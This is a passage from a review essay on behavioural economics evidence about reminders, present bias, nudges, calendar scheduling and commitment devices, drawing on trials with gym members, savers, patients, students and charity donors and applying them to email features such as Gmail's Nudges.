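The most direct test of expected against unexpected reminders involved small businesses in Mexico. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Why Small Firms Fail to Adopt Profitable Opportunities*, worked with a payments company that offered lower fees to almost 30,000 of its customers. The saving was worth 3% of profits for the median firm, and firms could claim it by filling in a form that took a few minutes. The company sent some firms a reminder on the seventh day, and had told some of these in the original offer to expect it.

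Ericson's model predicts that if owners know they may forget, announcing the reminder will make fewer of them act on the first day, but that didn't happen. By the eighth day, 25.5% of firms that received no reminder had accepted the offer. An unannounced reminder raised this by 3.9 percentage points, and an announced one raised it by another 2 points.

Gertler and colleagues suggest that the owners overestimated their memory, so the promise of a reminder gave them no extra reason to wait. They think announced reminders worked better because a company that promises a message and then sends it seems more trustworthy. In a follow-up survey, 39% of owners who received an announced reminder said it had changed their view of the offer's value, compared with 23% of those who received an unannounced one. The advantage of announced reminders was concentrated among owners who said they generally distrusted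 advertised offers.

This is good evidence against a general rule that companies should keep reminders secret, but weaker evidence about personal email. Some owners may have accepted on the first day because they trusted the offer, which would have hidden a tendency in others to wait. Someone who snoozes a colleague's message has no suspicious offer to worry about. The owners may also not have been very present-biased, since a deadline, which should help procrastinators, raised acceptance by 2 points among smaller firms and had no effect among larger ones.

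The trial supports the idea that reminders are particularly useful to people who procrastinate. In the survey sample, unannounced reminders had a larger effect on owners who described themselves as procrastinators, and on those who said they had poor memories. Ericson cites a savings experiment in which reminders also had a larger effect on present-biased people. The model can explain this, because people who delay have more time to forget.

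### How much depends on the assumptions

Ericson assumes that a forgotten task never comes back to mind by itself, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. A forgotten email often does come back to mind, for instance when the recipient searches for something else or meets the colleague. *Reminders through association* (2016) tests a way to create such moments deliberately. Someone who needs to post an application might picture the unusual flowers on their desk and link them to the application, so that seeing the flowers the next day reminds them to post it. Taubinsky's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2014) develops a different model, in which cues affect whether people are thinking about a task.

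Expected reminders do less harm if people tend to come across forgotten emails again. The recipient who replied on Monday did so because they might otherwise have forgotten the email for good. If they expect to see it again within the week, and a reply will be just as valuable then, they have little reason to hurry even without a promised reminder. Unexpected reminders also do less good in this case, because some people who get them would have remembered later anyway.

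The model also covers only a single task that the person does once. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) studied procrastination in students' academic work and found that present-biased students put off a single task but controlled themselves better when tasks were repeated. The model therefore probably fits replying to an awkward email request better than keeping up with routine correspondence, which is a repeated task.

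A more basic objection is that people often don't put tasks off. In *Task completion without commitment* (Freeman and Laughren, 2024), participants chose between doing a set of dull chores at once and doing them on a later day. They did the chores immediately in 78% of choices between two dates, and in 52% of cases even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Fear of forgetting is an unlikely reason, because the researchers sent reminders and required everyone to log in daily.

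This conflicts with the Berkeley experiment, in which students moved work to the later date. Students could divide the Berkeley tasks between dates, but the chores were all-or-nothing, which makes them more like answering an email. Perhaps many people like to get things out of the way. But an email program sends reminders about messages that people haven't dealt with, and those are more likely to be the ones they put off.

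Knowing which users are present-biased would help a company, but it can't tell from the timing of their actions alone. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that when someone becomes more likely to finish a task as its deadline approaches, the pattern fits any value of β, given suitable assumptions about how the costs and benefits vary from day to day. A user who always replies on the last day could be a procrastinator or just busy. Some people also miss deadlines because they forget, so researchers who assume perfect memory get biased estimates of present bias, as Ericson finds in the published version of the model.

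The last assumption is Ericson's long-run standard for harm, which judges outcomes as if β were 1. That standard needs its own defence. Some of the results don't depend on it, such as the naive recipient's loss when daily reminders keep them from ever replying. The sophisticated recipient's loss does depend on it. With either level of memory, they value both replying today and waiting at 2, so by their preferences on any given day the better memory leaves them no worse off.

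### What acts on present bias itself

When the recipient is sure to remember the email, waiting looks better than replying now by 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. If delay doesn't reduce the benefit and δ is 1, this gap equals (1 − β) × c, which here is 0.2 × 6. The gap doesn't depend on the benefit of the reply, so a message about how grateful the colleague will be wouldn't close it any more than a plain reminder would.

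Reducing the effort of replying does narrow the gap, which is why a good draft reply can help with more than memory. An immediate reward can also work. A reward available only today has to be worth more than 1.2, but one available every day has to be worth more than 6, the entire effort of replying, because the recipient could also get it by replying tomorrow.

Commitment devices make waiting less attractive, and some everyday arrangements, such as appointments, combine one with a reminder. *Appointments* (2021) studied men who were offered appointments for HIV tests, which came with reminders and a social cost for not turning up. Some men missed their appointment but got tested later, which suggests that the reminder prompted them, since the social cost applied only to the appointment. But reminders did not appear to explain the appointments' full effect. In another study cited in the paper,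 reminders explained one third of the increase in testing.

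## Do reminders change what people do, and what do they cost the people who get them?

If a reminder only helps people remember, sending reminders to a random half of a group shows how much people leave undone because they forget. Economists have run such trials with gym members, savers, patients, students and charity donors, and the reminders usually had a modest effect in the intended direction. Far fewer researchers have measured the downsides for the people who received them.

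### Gym members

A gym is a good place to study reminders because exercise takes effort now and brings benefits later, members have already paid, and their entry cards record every visit. Habla and Muller (2016) registered a trial, *Email reminders and gym attendance*, at a large Swedish gym and published the results in 2021. It covered 2,463 people who had recently bought a twelve-month membership. From January to April 2017, half of them received a short weekly email. One email mentioned that the gym offered more than 200 classes a week, and several described the benefits of exercise.

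The emails increased gym visits by 13%, with a larger rise for classes (19%) than for free training (11%). The effect lasted for the three months after the emails stopped. Members went only about once a week, so the increase was 0.12 visits a week, or roughly one and a half over the trial.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. By chance, the members who later got the emails had been going to the gym slightly less often (0.88 visits a week, against 0.98 for the others), and the 13% estimate corrects for this. A simple comparison of the two groups during the trial gives 7%, which could more easily be due to chance. The lasting effect is even less certain, because part of it comes from a single week in which the gym sent everyone a newsletter and the members who had been getting reminders responded more.

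Habla and Muller think limited attention and habit explain the results best. Their data on class bookings help to separate forgetting from present bias. Members cancelled 42% of their bookings, mostly on the day of the class. A present-biased person would book while the effort is days away and cancel when it arrives, but someone whose week turned out busier than expected would also cancel. The emails seem to have increased bookings by about 13%, but they didn't clearly reduce the share that members cancelled. So they helped people think of planning, with little sign that they helped people stick to the plan, as one would expect if reminders leave β unchanged.

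Besides reminding someone to go, an email from a gym may make them feel guilty about a membership they hardly use. Guilt makes staying at home unpleasant right away, so it could get a present-biased person to go even if they hadn't forgotten. In the example of the colleague's email, waiting looked better than replying by 1.2, so guilt worth more than 1.2 on each day of waiting would be enough to make the person reply. The Swedish emails were general and didn't mention anyone's attendance, so guilt probably had little effect there.

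Before the trial, the researchers asked all the members whether they thought reminders would help them, and planned to report the effect separately for those who said yes. That comparison would help software designers decide whom to remind. The researchers instead published the effect according to whether members opened the email that asked the question, and it was much the same in both groups (12% and 14%).

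The speed of people's responses is another clue to why reminders work. Calzolari and Nardotto (2011), in *Nudging with information*, sent weekly emails to students who used a gym in Bologna. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely to visit in the day or so after an email, and this effect didn't fade over months of emails. *Effective Reminders*, the version published in 2017, also reports that students responded within hours of each new email. Students who had learned something useful from the first email would have little reason to respond to the twentieth, so the pattern suggests that they had been forgetting to go.

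Present bias alone can't explain a reminder's effect, because in Calzolari and Nardotto's model an email doesn't change the present-bias parameter, β, or the effort and benefit of a visit. The email can matter only if the student hadn't thought of going or if it gives them a new reason to go.

Money already spent may be such a reason. A monthly pass cost €45 and a single visit €6, so the pass paid for itself on the eighth visit. An email raised the chance of a visit by 7.1 percentage points before students reached that point and by 4.2 points afterward. Calzolari and Nardotto suggest that the emails reminded students of what they had paid and made them want their money's worth. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the emails themselves invited students to look up how much each visit was costing them.

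Students who had been going less often than average gained 1.9 visits a month relative to the comparison group, a rise of about 25%, while frequent visitors hardly changed. The main analysis in the 2011 version included only 50 students who got the emails and 94 who didn't. The comparison group also included people who had used the gym the year before, so random assignment didn't decide who belonged to it. The Swedish trial is much larger and has a cleaner design, so its 16% figure for infrequent visitors is probably more reliable.

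### Savers

Saving, like exercise, requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2016), in *Getting to the Top of the Mind*, worked with three banks, in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, whose clients had recently opened accounts for a particular savings goal. The banks sent some clients a monthly reminder by text message or letter. The trials were large, with 9,652 clients in the 2008 Bolivian sample alone, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders and Incentives to Save in Bolivia*.

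According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that tests financial products, the reminders raised the share of clients who reached a savings goal from 55% to 58% on average. About 42% of the clients who got the messages still missed the goal.

Mentioning the client's own goal seems to help. *Do Reminders Increase Saving?*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that clients in Peru whose letters named their own reason for saving saved 16% more than clients who got no letter, while general letters had no significant effect. In the published version, messages worked best when they mentioned both the goal and a financial incentive.

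An extra reminder after a late deposit had no effect beyond that of the monthly reminders. This is slightly discouraging for email programs, which usually prompt people after a delay, but these clients were already hearing from their bank every month.

As in Bologna, the savers' response to reminders suggests that forgetting played a part, because present bias alone wouldn't make them respond. But the reminders also appeared to work better for present-biased clients, as Ericson would predict.

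Some of what looks like present bias may also really be inattention. A parent might plan in January to save for school fees due in September, then forget about the fees and spend the money. A present-biased parent could break the plan in the same way, but the forgetful parent might need only a text message in April. In the earlier version of *Getting to the Top of Mind*, Karlan, McConnell and colleagues note that their model of inattention shares some predictions with models of present bias. In 2016 they wrote that their results "do not map neatly into existing models", and they offered a new model in which people overlook exceptional expenses.

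### Patients and students

*When Incentives Aren't Enough* (Yu, Stolove and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of memory and motivation better than any of these. The trial offered people in Mozambique money for keeping up their HIV medication. Payments alone increased adherence by 10.6 percentage points, and payments with reminders increased it by 24.3. Both groups stood to earn money, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the additional 13.7 points.

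Yu and colleagues argue that people forgot both the daily medicine and the fact that they could earn a payment. Some of the benefit of the reminders therefore came from making the payments work better, and we can't tell from the figures what reminders would achieve without payments. Medicine is also a favourable case for reminders. Taking a pill requires very little effort, so present bias gives people little reason to put it off, and forgetting is a bigger obstacle than it would be for a run or a difficult email.

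Reminders can't do much for people who already remember. Barron, Damgaard and Gravert (2022), in *When Do Reminders Work?*, studied 4,226 pregnant women in South Africa who were supposed to take iron pills daily. The women already reported taking an average of 6.5 out of 7 pills, and reminders twice a week for four weeks increased reported adherence by 2 to 3 percentage points. When the messages also contained health information, adherence fell, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

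Reminding people of a deadline can also backfire. *Combating Procrastination on Massive Online Open Courses via Optimal Calls to Action* describes a randomised trial of messages about unfinished assignments on a leading Chinese platform for online courses. Telling students how many of their classmates had finished made them more likely to complete the work and quicker to do so. Reminding them of the deadline was counterproductive, particularly for students taking few courses. The paper suggests that these students saw that the deadline was still far away and relaxed.

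The reminder here may itself have led people to think they had time to wait, whereas in Ericson's model people wait because they trust that a later reminder will come. An email program that shows "due in nine days" beside a task could have the same effect. Some prompts have no detectable effect, such as an on-screen alert that the economist Richard Patterson tested on students in an online course.

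### How large are the effects when every trial counts?

Striking results are easier to publish, so published trials as a group can make nudges look more powerful than they are. Suppose that a quarter of people do something without a nudge, and researchers test a nudge on 100 people, with another 100 for comparison. The difference between the groups has to be about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the nudge really adds 1.4 points, the trial can reach significance only by overestimating the effect more than eightfold. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will see a lot of large effects. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference of about 1.2 points would be significant.

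DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%. In a comparison sample from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

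Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies, a collection that *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* calls the most comprehensive so far. They concluded that nudging was effective and widely applicable, but also reported a moderate publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a stronger correction for that bias and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also read the data quite differently, as their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, shows.

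Maier and colleagues found no evidence of an average effect across a very mixed collection of studies, but that doesn't show that reminders do nothing. The government trials are more informative because DellaVigna and Linos included every trial the two units had run, so selective publication couldn't inflate the result. The average effect was still clearly above zero, and the 3-point gain among savers was roughly similar in size. A new reminder feature will probably change what a few people in a hundred do, and a much larger effect would be surprising.

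Another way round the problem is to test many ideas at once on the same population. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes on more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain. Some programmes increased visits by 9% to 27%, according to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*. The 27% figure is probably too high, because chance usually inflates the best result out of 54.

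Only 8% of the programmes, about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that exercise "is hard to change and this change is hard to endure". The three months of extra visits in Sweden look unusual by comparison.

### What is known about email features

No results from controlled tests of Gmail's Nudges or similar features in other email programs appear to be public. Google may well have tested Nudges on a random group of users before turning it on for everyone, but people outside the company can't tell whether it leads anyone to answer more email.

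The share of nudged messages that people answer wouldn't show whether nudges change what people do, because they would have answered some of those messages anyway. In Sarrafzadeh and colleagues' logs, Outlook users dealt with about 14% of the messages they had marked for later. If Google reported the same figure for nudged messages, the nudges might have caused all of those replies or none of them.

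A proper test would turn the feature off for a random group of users but still record which of their messages it would have brought back. The effect of the nudge would be the difference in reply rates between those messages and the ones Gmail did bring back. The test still wouldn't show whether the extra replies were a good thing. If someone had decided not to answer a former colleague, but then replied because an orange prompt made them uncomfortable, that reply would count as a success.

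The existing trials are only a rough guide to what such a test would find. The gym members had bought a membership and the savers had set a goal, so the senders had good evidence of what these people wanted. Gmail, by contrast, has to choose which of other people's messages to remind the user about. But a Gmail nudge has an advantage over a gym's weekly email because it concerns a specific task the user can do on the spot.

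### Annoyance

Unsubscribing is one of the few visible signs that a reminder burdens the people who get it. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) ran a trial with the Danish charity DanChurchAid, which emailed 17,391 past donors and asked them to give within ten days. Half would get a second email a week later if they hadn't given or unsubscribed by then.

In the group that got the reminder, 46 people gave, compared with 30 in the other group. But 318 people unsubscribed, compared with 186. The charity lost about eight extra subscribers for each extra donor. The increase in donors could be chance (p = 0.066), but the increase in people unsubscribing is far too large to be chance.

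A second email also gives people a second chance to unsubscribe, so these figures alone don't prove that the reminder annoyed anyone. Damgaard and Gravert's next experiment is better evidence. The charity sent about 43,500 past donors requests that differed in only one sentence. When that sentence said that subscribers usually heard from the charity once a month, 0.49% unsubscribed. When it promised only one email in the next three months, 0.30% did. The difference must therefore reflect how people felt about future emails.

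From these responses, the researchers estimated that each reminder imposed $2.35 worth of annoyance, guilt and lost time on a person who didn't give, while the charity gained a net $0.18. In the published version, *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) calculate that ignoring such costs would overstate the benefit to donors by a factor of ten.

The $2.35 estimate can't apply to reminders in general. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, the writer counts 20 to 30 digital reminders on a typical day, including some from a meditation app, a calendar and a language course. At $2.35 each, they would cost $47 to $70 a day, and anyone who found them that unpleasant would have turned them off. The estimate also depends on a model in which donors carefully weigh future annoyance against the future pleasure of giving. A request for money probably makes people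 feel much guiltier than a calendar alert does.

The purpose of the reminder matters too. Of the pregnant women in South Africa, 0.5% unsubscribed, compared with 3.7% of the Danish donors who were due a reminder. Barron and colleagues suggest that the health service wanted the same thing as the women, while the charity and its donors may have had different interests, and that taking a pill requires less of people than donating. Also, fewer than a quarter of the women invited chose to join the study, so those who dislike text messages had mostly ruled themselves out.

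Low unsubscription rates can hide a lot of annoyance, because present-biased people also put off turning reminders off. Suppose that finding the right setting takes 2 units of effort. For a naive user with β = 0.8, waiting until tomorrow reduces the perceived effort by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 but adds another day of annoyance, discounted to 0.8 of its size. They will keep putting it off unless the annoyance exceeds 0.5 units a day. Someone with no present bias would turn the reminders off at a much lower level of annoyance, since it comes back every day. About 9% of the Swedish gym members who got the weekly emails had unsubscribed by the end of the trial, which should be read as the minimum share who didn't want them.

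### Attention and other people's inboxes

Calzolari and Nardotto also warn that if people received reminders for every worthwhile activity, the messages would compete for attention and the original problem would return. *Reminders through association* gives a reason to expect this, since a cue works better when it stands out from whatever else a person sees at the time. An orange prompt is easier to miss in an inbox that already holds seven like it.

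Even a reminder that works may take time from something else. A gym's entry records show an extra visit but not what the member would otherwise have done that evening, and a bank's records don't show what a client gave up to save. If some of the extra gym visits replaced a run in the park, the real gain in exercise was less than 13%. Similarly, someone might answer three old emails that Gmail has brought back and not get to a more important one that it hasn't. A trial that counts only replies to nudged messages would record the three replies as a gain.

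But reminders can also free up attention. Barron and colleagues gave the South African women a choice between two payments, one with daily reminders for the next two weeks and one without. When the payments were equal, 83% chose the reminders. When the women had to give up money to get the reminders, about 40% still chose them, even though the messages had barely changed what they did.

The researchers think that remembering a daily pill takes mental effort, which a reminder spares people even if they would have remembered anyway. Women who had already received reminders were keener to have more, which fits this explanation. So a reminder can be worth having without changing anyone's behaviour, and a trial that measures only behaviour will miss this benefit. Gmail's snooze button presumably has the same benefit, because it lets someone stop thinking about the colleague's email for a while.

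Unlike a reminder to take a pill or go to the gym, an email reminder to one person often creates work for another. Gmail can prompt the recipient of a message to reply and, if they don't, may prompt the sender to follow up. If the sender does, the recipient has a second email to deal with, which could set off another nudge.

Some of these follow-ups are welcome, especially when the recipient has forgotten. Others reach people who were deliberately waiting to reply, as some of the Microsoft employees Sarrafzadeh and colleagues interviewed did. The sender's email program records the follow-up as a completed task, but the recipient has to deal with it. The recipient may use a different program and never have had the chance to turn the feature off. None of the trials above measured this burden on other people, because a reminder to go to the gym doesn't give anyone else a message to answer.

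### What people would pay to get nudges or avoid them

Asking people to choose between a nudge and money gives a single figure for all the benefits and drawbacks they notice. The best-known example involves home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. These reports are nudges rather than simple reminders, but like reminders, they arrive without being requested.

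Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied the reports with a gas and electricity company in New York State. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, about half of 19,929 households received up to four reports over one winter. The last report came with a survey that offered choices such as a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque plus four more reports. Anyone who preferred the second option valued the four extra reports at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to avoid the reports.

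On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another year of reports, but one in five would pay at least $9, and 34% didn't want the reports even if they were free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

To save energy, households gave up about $2.10 each in money, time, comfort and peace of mind. After subtracting such costs, J-PAL puts the reports' net gain to society at $0.77 per household. Ordinary evaluations leave those costs out and would have put the gain almost four times as high. Even the smaller net gain is a better result than the Danish charity's reminders achieved for donors.

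Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure because people may underestimate how much a reminder will help them, as the online workers in Bronchetti and colleagues' experiment did. Someone who turns down a useful reminder for that reason would be better off with it by their own standards. But the refusal alone doesn't show whether the person has misjudged their memory or finds the messages unpleasant, and a company that wants people to use its product more has an incentive to assume they have misjudged their memory.

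When opinions are so divided, choosing who gets the message matters more than improving it. Allcott and Kessler developed an algorithm to predict which households should get the energy reports, and calculated that using it would double the gains. An email program could similarly learn from the suggestions each user dismisses, or ask people after a month whether they still want reminders.

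## Does putting a goal on the calendar, or committing to it, work better?

A reminder can bring a run back to mind, but the runner still has to find time for it. Google's Goals feature booked that time in the user's calendar, based on Ariely's theory that meetings crowd out whatever people intend to do but haven't scheduled. A commitment device goes further by restricting or penalising a change of mind.

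Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on exercise and studying. Booking time made little difference in most trials. In one trial, limits on distracting websites had much larger effects, although the participants were volunteers.

### What happens to scheduled tasks

Structured is a planner app in which users give each task a day and usually a time. Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, followed 957 new users for six weeks and logged what happened to 24,265 tasks. Users completed 26.4% of the tasks without moving them and 23.1% after moving them at least once. They abandoned 32.0% and still had 18.5% open at the end.

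Users completed 49.9% of tasks with a set time and 23.1% of tasks assigned only to a day, as one would expect if specific plans help people act. But users decided which tasks to give a time, and may have chosen the ones they were most determined to do or that had a fixed time anyway, such as a dentist's appointment. Only 416 tasks had no set time, and the study had no comparison group. The logs therefore can't show whether the app helped anyone get more done.

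Even the descriptive figures are rough, because "abandoned" includes tasks that people did but never ticked off. Users marked 77.6% of timed tasks as complete later than they had planned, typically by about an hour, but some may have finished on time and ticked the task off later. Three of the six researchers work for Structured.

Users never moved 58.4% of their tasks, but 38.3% were moved three or more times. Some of those moves were probably automatic, because the app carries recurring tasks forward. Tasks that were moved more often were slightly more likely to get done, but Halder and colleagues doubt that moving a task helps. They think people keep moving tasks they still mean to do and stop touching those they have given up on. If so, a user who keeps postponing a run may be more interested in it than one who ignores it, which is useful for any product that tries to learn from postponements.

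### Booking gym visits

In 2016, economists ran a randomised experiment to test whether booking a time changes behaviour. They paid 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest $20 each to fill in an online form. Half chose the days and hours when they would work out over the next two weeks, and could then get an email with calendar invitations for those sessions. The others filled in a similar form about the previous two weeks.

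The planners scheduled an average of 7.0 visits and made 2.3, while the comparison group made 2.6. After adjusting for how often members had been going before, the researchers could rule out an increase in visits of more than about 2%.

The members seem to have taken the exercise seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to go on a day they had planned as on any other. Without a comparison group, that would have looked like strong evidence that planning works, even though members may have picked days when they would have gone anyway, or gone on a planned day instead of another one. Users of Structured may do the same with their timed tasks.

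Before the trial, about 60% of the members agreed at least somewhat that they went less than they wanted because they didn't set time aside and their schedules then filled up. This closely matches Ariely's explanation. Yet planning had no detectable benefit for these members or for those who used an online calendar.

Present bias may explain why. Suppose the recipient of the colleague's email books the reply for ten o'clock on Wednesday. The booking keeps meetings out of that hour, but when the hour comes, replying on Thursday still looks better. The booking changes the decision only if missing the slot causes enough immediate disappointment, which would work like guilt about an unused gym membership. A calendar that automatically reschedules a missed session, as Goals did, may make missing it feel less like a failure and so weaken this effect.

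The gym trial was only an approximate test of Goals. Members planned once, for two weeks, whereas Goals kept booking sessions for as long as the user wanted them. The researchers also couldn't see whether members had added the invitations to their calendars.

### Booking study time

*Low-Touch Attempts to Improve Time Management among Traditional and Online College Students* (Oreopoulos, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) reports a closer test, which put students' plans directly into Google Calendar. The trials covered more than 9,000 students at two campuses of the University of Toronto and at Western Governors University, which teaches only online.

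In Toronto, students in the planning group set a target for weekly study hours and filled a calendar with their classes, paid work and sleep. They then had to add study sessions until the hours matched their target. About 84% gave a Gmail address, and the researchers loaded their finished calendars into Google Calendar. Most students also signed up for text messages from an older student, who checked on them every week and sent study tips shortly before some of the planned sessions.

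The Toronto students who made a plan reported studying nearly two hours more a week than the comparison group, but their grades didn't improve. Planning had no effect on how many credits students earned at any of the three sites. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that study time and grades are only weakly related, so two more hours may be too few to show up in grades. Students also reported their own study time after the planning exercise had told them how much they ought to study.

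After classes, paid work, commuting and sleep, the median Toronto student had more than 90 hours a week left and spent 12 of them studying. Reserving an hour helps when another commitment would otherwise fill it, but most of these students had plenty of free hours. They still fell far short of the targets they had set themselves, and the researchers suspect that procrastination was part of the reason.

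*Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?* (Andor, Fels and colleagues, 2018) reports trials of a planning prompt in four online courses on two German platforms, with 15,574 participants in all. Early in the course, a pop-up asked a random half of them when they would study next and offered to email them a reminder shortly before. The others saw a pop-up that encouraged them to keep going. In their registration for the trials, *Present Bias and Nudges*, the team argued that present bias helps explain why so few people finish these courses.

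The prompt had no overall effect on the share of people who earned a certificate, though the results were compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a 3% rise. It also had no clear effect on how long people studied, how stressed they felt or how satisfied they were, but only a minority answered the questions about stress and satisfaction.

About 30% of those who saw the prompt used it to schedule a session at least once. The 7% and 3% limits apply to everyone who saw it. The estimate for those who used it is much less precise, ranging from a 26% fall to a 10% rise. A company deciding whether to add such a feature mainly needs the range for everyone who saw the prompt, because it can offer the feature but can't make people use it.

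In one of the four courses, the prompt raised the share who earned a certificate by 3.4 percentage points, or 19%. That result was only weakly significant and could be a fluke. If the effect was real, it may have come from the reminder sent with each booking rather than the booking itself, because a technical error had halved the usual number of emails from this course's teachers. This was the first of the four trials, and Andor and colleagues acknowledge that stopping after it would have led them to a seriously misleading conclusion.

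Other trials in online courses have had mixed results. In a trial reported in 2016, Rachel Baker, Brent Evans and Thomas Dee invited a random group of the 18,043 students in an online course to schedule their first lecture. The invitation had no effect early in the course and weakly significant negative effects later. According to Andor and colleagues, only 13% of those invited scheduled anything. *Does Inducing Students to Schedule Lecture Watching in Online Classes* (Baker, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes a later trial in a course that counted towards a degree, where scheduling raised students' initial scores.

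The most encouraging result comes from *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, in which Yeomans and Reich (2017) asked students to describe in their own words how they planned to take part, not only when. According to Andor and colleagues, this raised completion by 29%. But students whose plans focused on specific times were unlikely to finish. They may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is weak evidence that naming a time does harm. It does suggest that the benefit came from another part of the exercise, such as thinking about how to do the work or what might get in the way. The prompt was also part of a pre-course survey, so it reached only students willing to answer one.

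### Why a plan can help with a flu shot

Planning prompts have a much better record with things people do once. Trials have found increases in voting, cancer screening and vaccination. In 2011 Katherine Milkman, David Laibson and colleagues published a trial of 3,272 people eligible for a flu shot. Asking people to plan a date and time raised the vaccination rate, but asking only for a date didn't detectably raise it.

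The prompts worked at places that offered the shots on a single day, but not at those that offered them on several. Present bias could produce this pattern. A clinic that is open only today works like a deadline, so someone who wants the shot will probably go if they remember and have kept the hour free, and a plan helps with both. If the clinic opens again tomorrow, a naive person with a good plan can still put off the shot.

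In the first case, the obstacles are forgetting and busy schedules, which a plan can remove. The second case adds a third obstacle that a plan doesn't remove. Most gym visits and study sessions are like the second case, because they can nearly always be put off to another day.

Plans may also do less for repeated activities such as exercise. People who exercise regularly often have a routine already, and a plan may just put that routine in writing. A plan to exercise on Tuesday can also lead someone to skip Wednesday, leaving the total unchanged.

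People also tend to be too ambitious about how often they will act. The gym members planned three times as many visits as they made. They turned up for 35% of the visits on their first planned day, but only 27% on their third. Perhaps each plan matters less to people when they have made many, or they get discouraged once they fall behind. A calendar could suggest a smaller goal after a bad first week, since rescheduling the same number of sessions would leave the user just as far behind.

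Replying to the former colleague falls between the two cases, because the recipient does it only once but can do it on any day. A planning prompt should therefore help more if the colleague needs an answer by Friday, and most if the recipient has only one free hour before then. For an email with no deadline, choosing a time may help little more than an ordinary reminder would.

### Limits on distracting websites

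If a booked hour leaves people free to put a task off, software could instead restrict what else they do. Richard Patterson, the economist whose on-screen alerts for students had no detectable effect, tested them alongside two other tools. Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, recruited 657 students from a free nine-week statistics course at Stanford. All of them installed a program that tracked their computer use and let them see reports on it. A random draw put each student in one of four groups:

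- The comparison group got only the reports.
- The second group had a daily limit on distracting websites. Once they reached it, the program blocked those sites, and students had to give a reason for each site they wanted to unblock. An email at 6:45 every morning told them their current limit and asked whether they wanted to change it.
- The third group saw an alert after every half-hour they spent on distracting sites, with a link to the course.
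- The fourth group could block distracting sites for 15, 30 or 60 minutes when they opened the course website.

Students with a daily limit spent 5.5 hours (24%) more on the course than the comparison group. They handed in about one more homework assignment, and their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher, roughly the gap in this course between students with doctorates and students with bachelor's degrees. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to complete the course, a 40% increase.

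Neither of the other tools had a detectable effect on any of these outcomes, but each group had only about 160 students, so the study could have missed an effect. For the alerts, the results are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall in completion to an 11-point rise. The estimate for the daily limit is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 points, and the increase in study time was only weakly significant. Limits probably help students like these, but the true effect could be much smaller than 40%.

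The three tools differed in when students had to decide. At 6:45 in the morning, the temptation to browse is still hours away, so browsing and studying are both in the future and β applies to both. By the time an alert appears, the student is already enjoying the website and would have to start studying now. The short block also took effect immediately, so accepting it, like heeding an alert, involved a sacrifice when a present-biased person is least willing to make one. Students saw the offer of a short block about nine times on average and accepted it about twice.

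It is less clear that the blocking itself was responsible. Students in this group set an average limit of 2.7 hours a day but spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on unproductive activities. They exceeded their limit only about four times during the course. Some may have stopped early because they knew a block was coming. But the daily morning email also reminded them of a goal they had set, which Patterson notes could have helped with memory. A fifth group that got the email without the block would have separated the two explanations.

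The program set each student's default limit to the goal they had stated in a survey before the course. On average, students changed it less than once. So even naive students, who would never have looked for a limit, got one, and they could raise it the next morning.

Because students could raise the limit on their distracting time, it may also have become less effective as the course went on. By the end, students who were still using the program allowed themselves nearly twice as much distracting time as in the first week. The gap in study time between them and the comparison group was also largest at the beginning.

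Only 18% of eligible students volunteered, in return for up to $12 in gift cards, and on average they wanted to spend an hour less a day on distracting sites. Because all four groups consisted of volunteers, self-selection can't explain why the limits did better than the alerts. But it does make the results a poor guide to what would happen if a company set limits for all its users. The benefits also seemed to go mainly to students who cared a lot about finishing on time and to those whose background suggested they would do well anyway.

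### Choosing one's own deadlines and penalties

People can also commit themselves to a deadline. In an experiment that Ariely published with Klaus Wertenbroch in 2002, students earned money by proofreading papers over three weeks. Those who could set their own binding interim deadlines did better than those with a single deadline at the end, but students who were assigned evenly spaced deadlines did better still. Patterson takes this as a sign that the students were partly naive, since they knew that deadlines would help but didn't set the best ones.

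A later study by Bisin and Hyndman also found that students wanted to set their own deadlines, but the deadlines didn't appear to make them more likely to finish.

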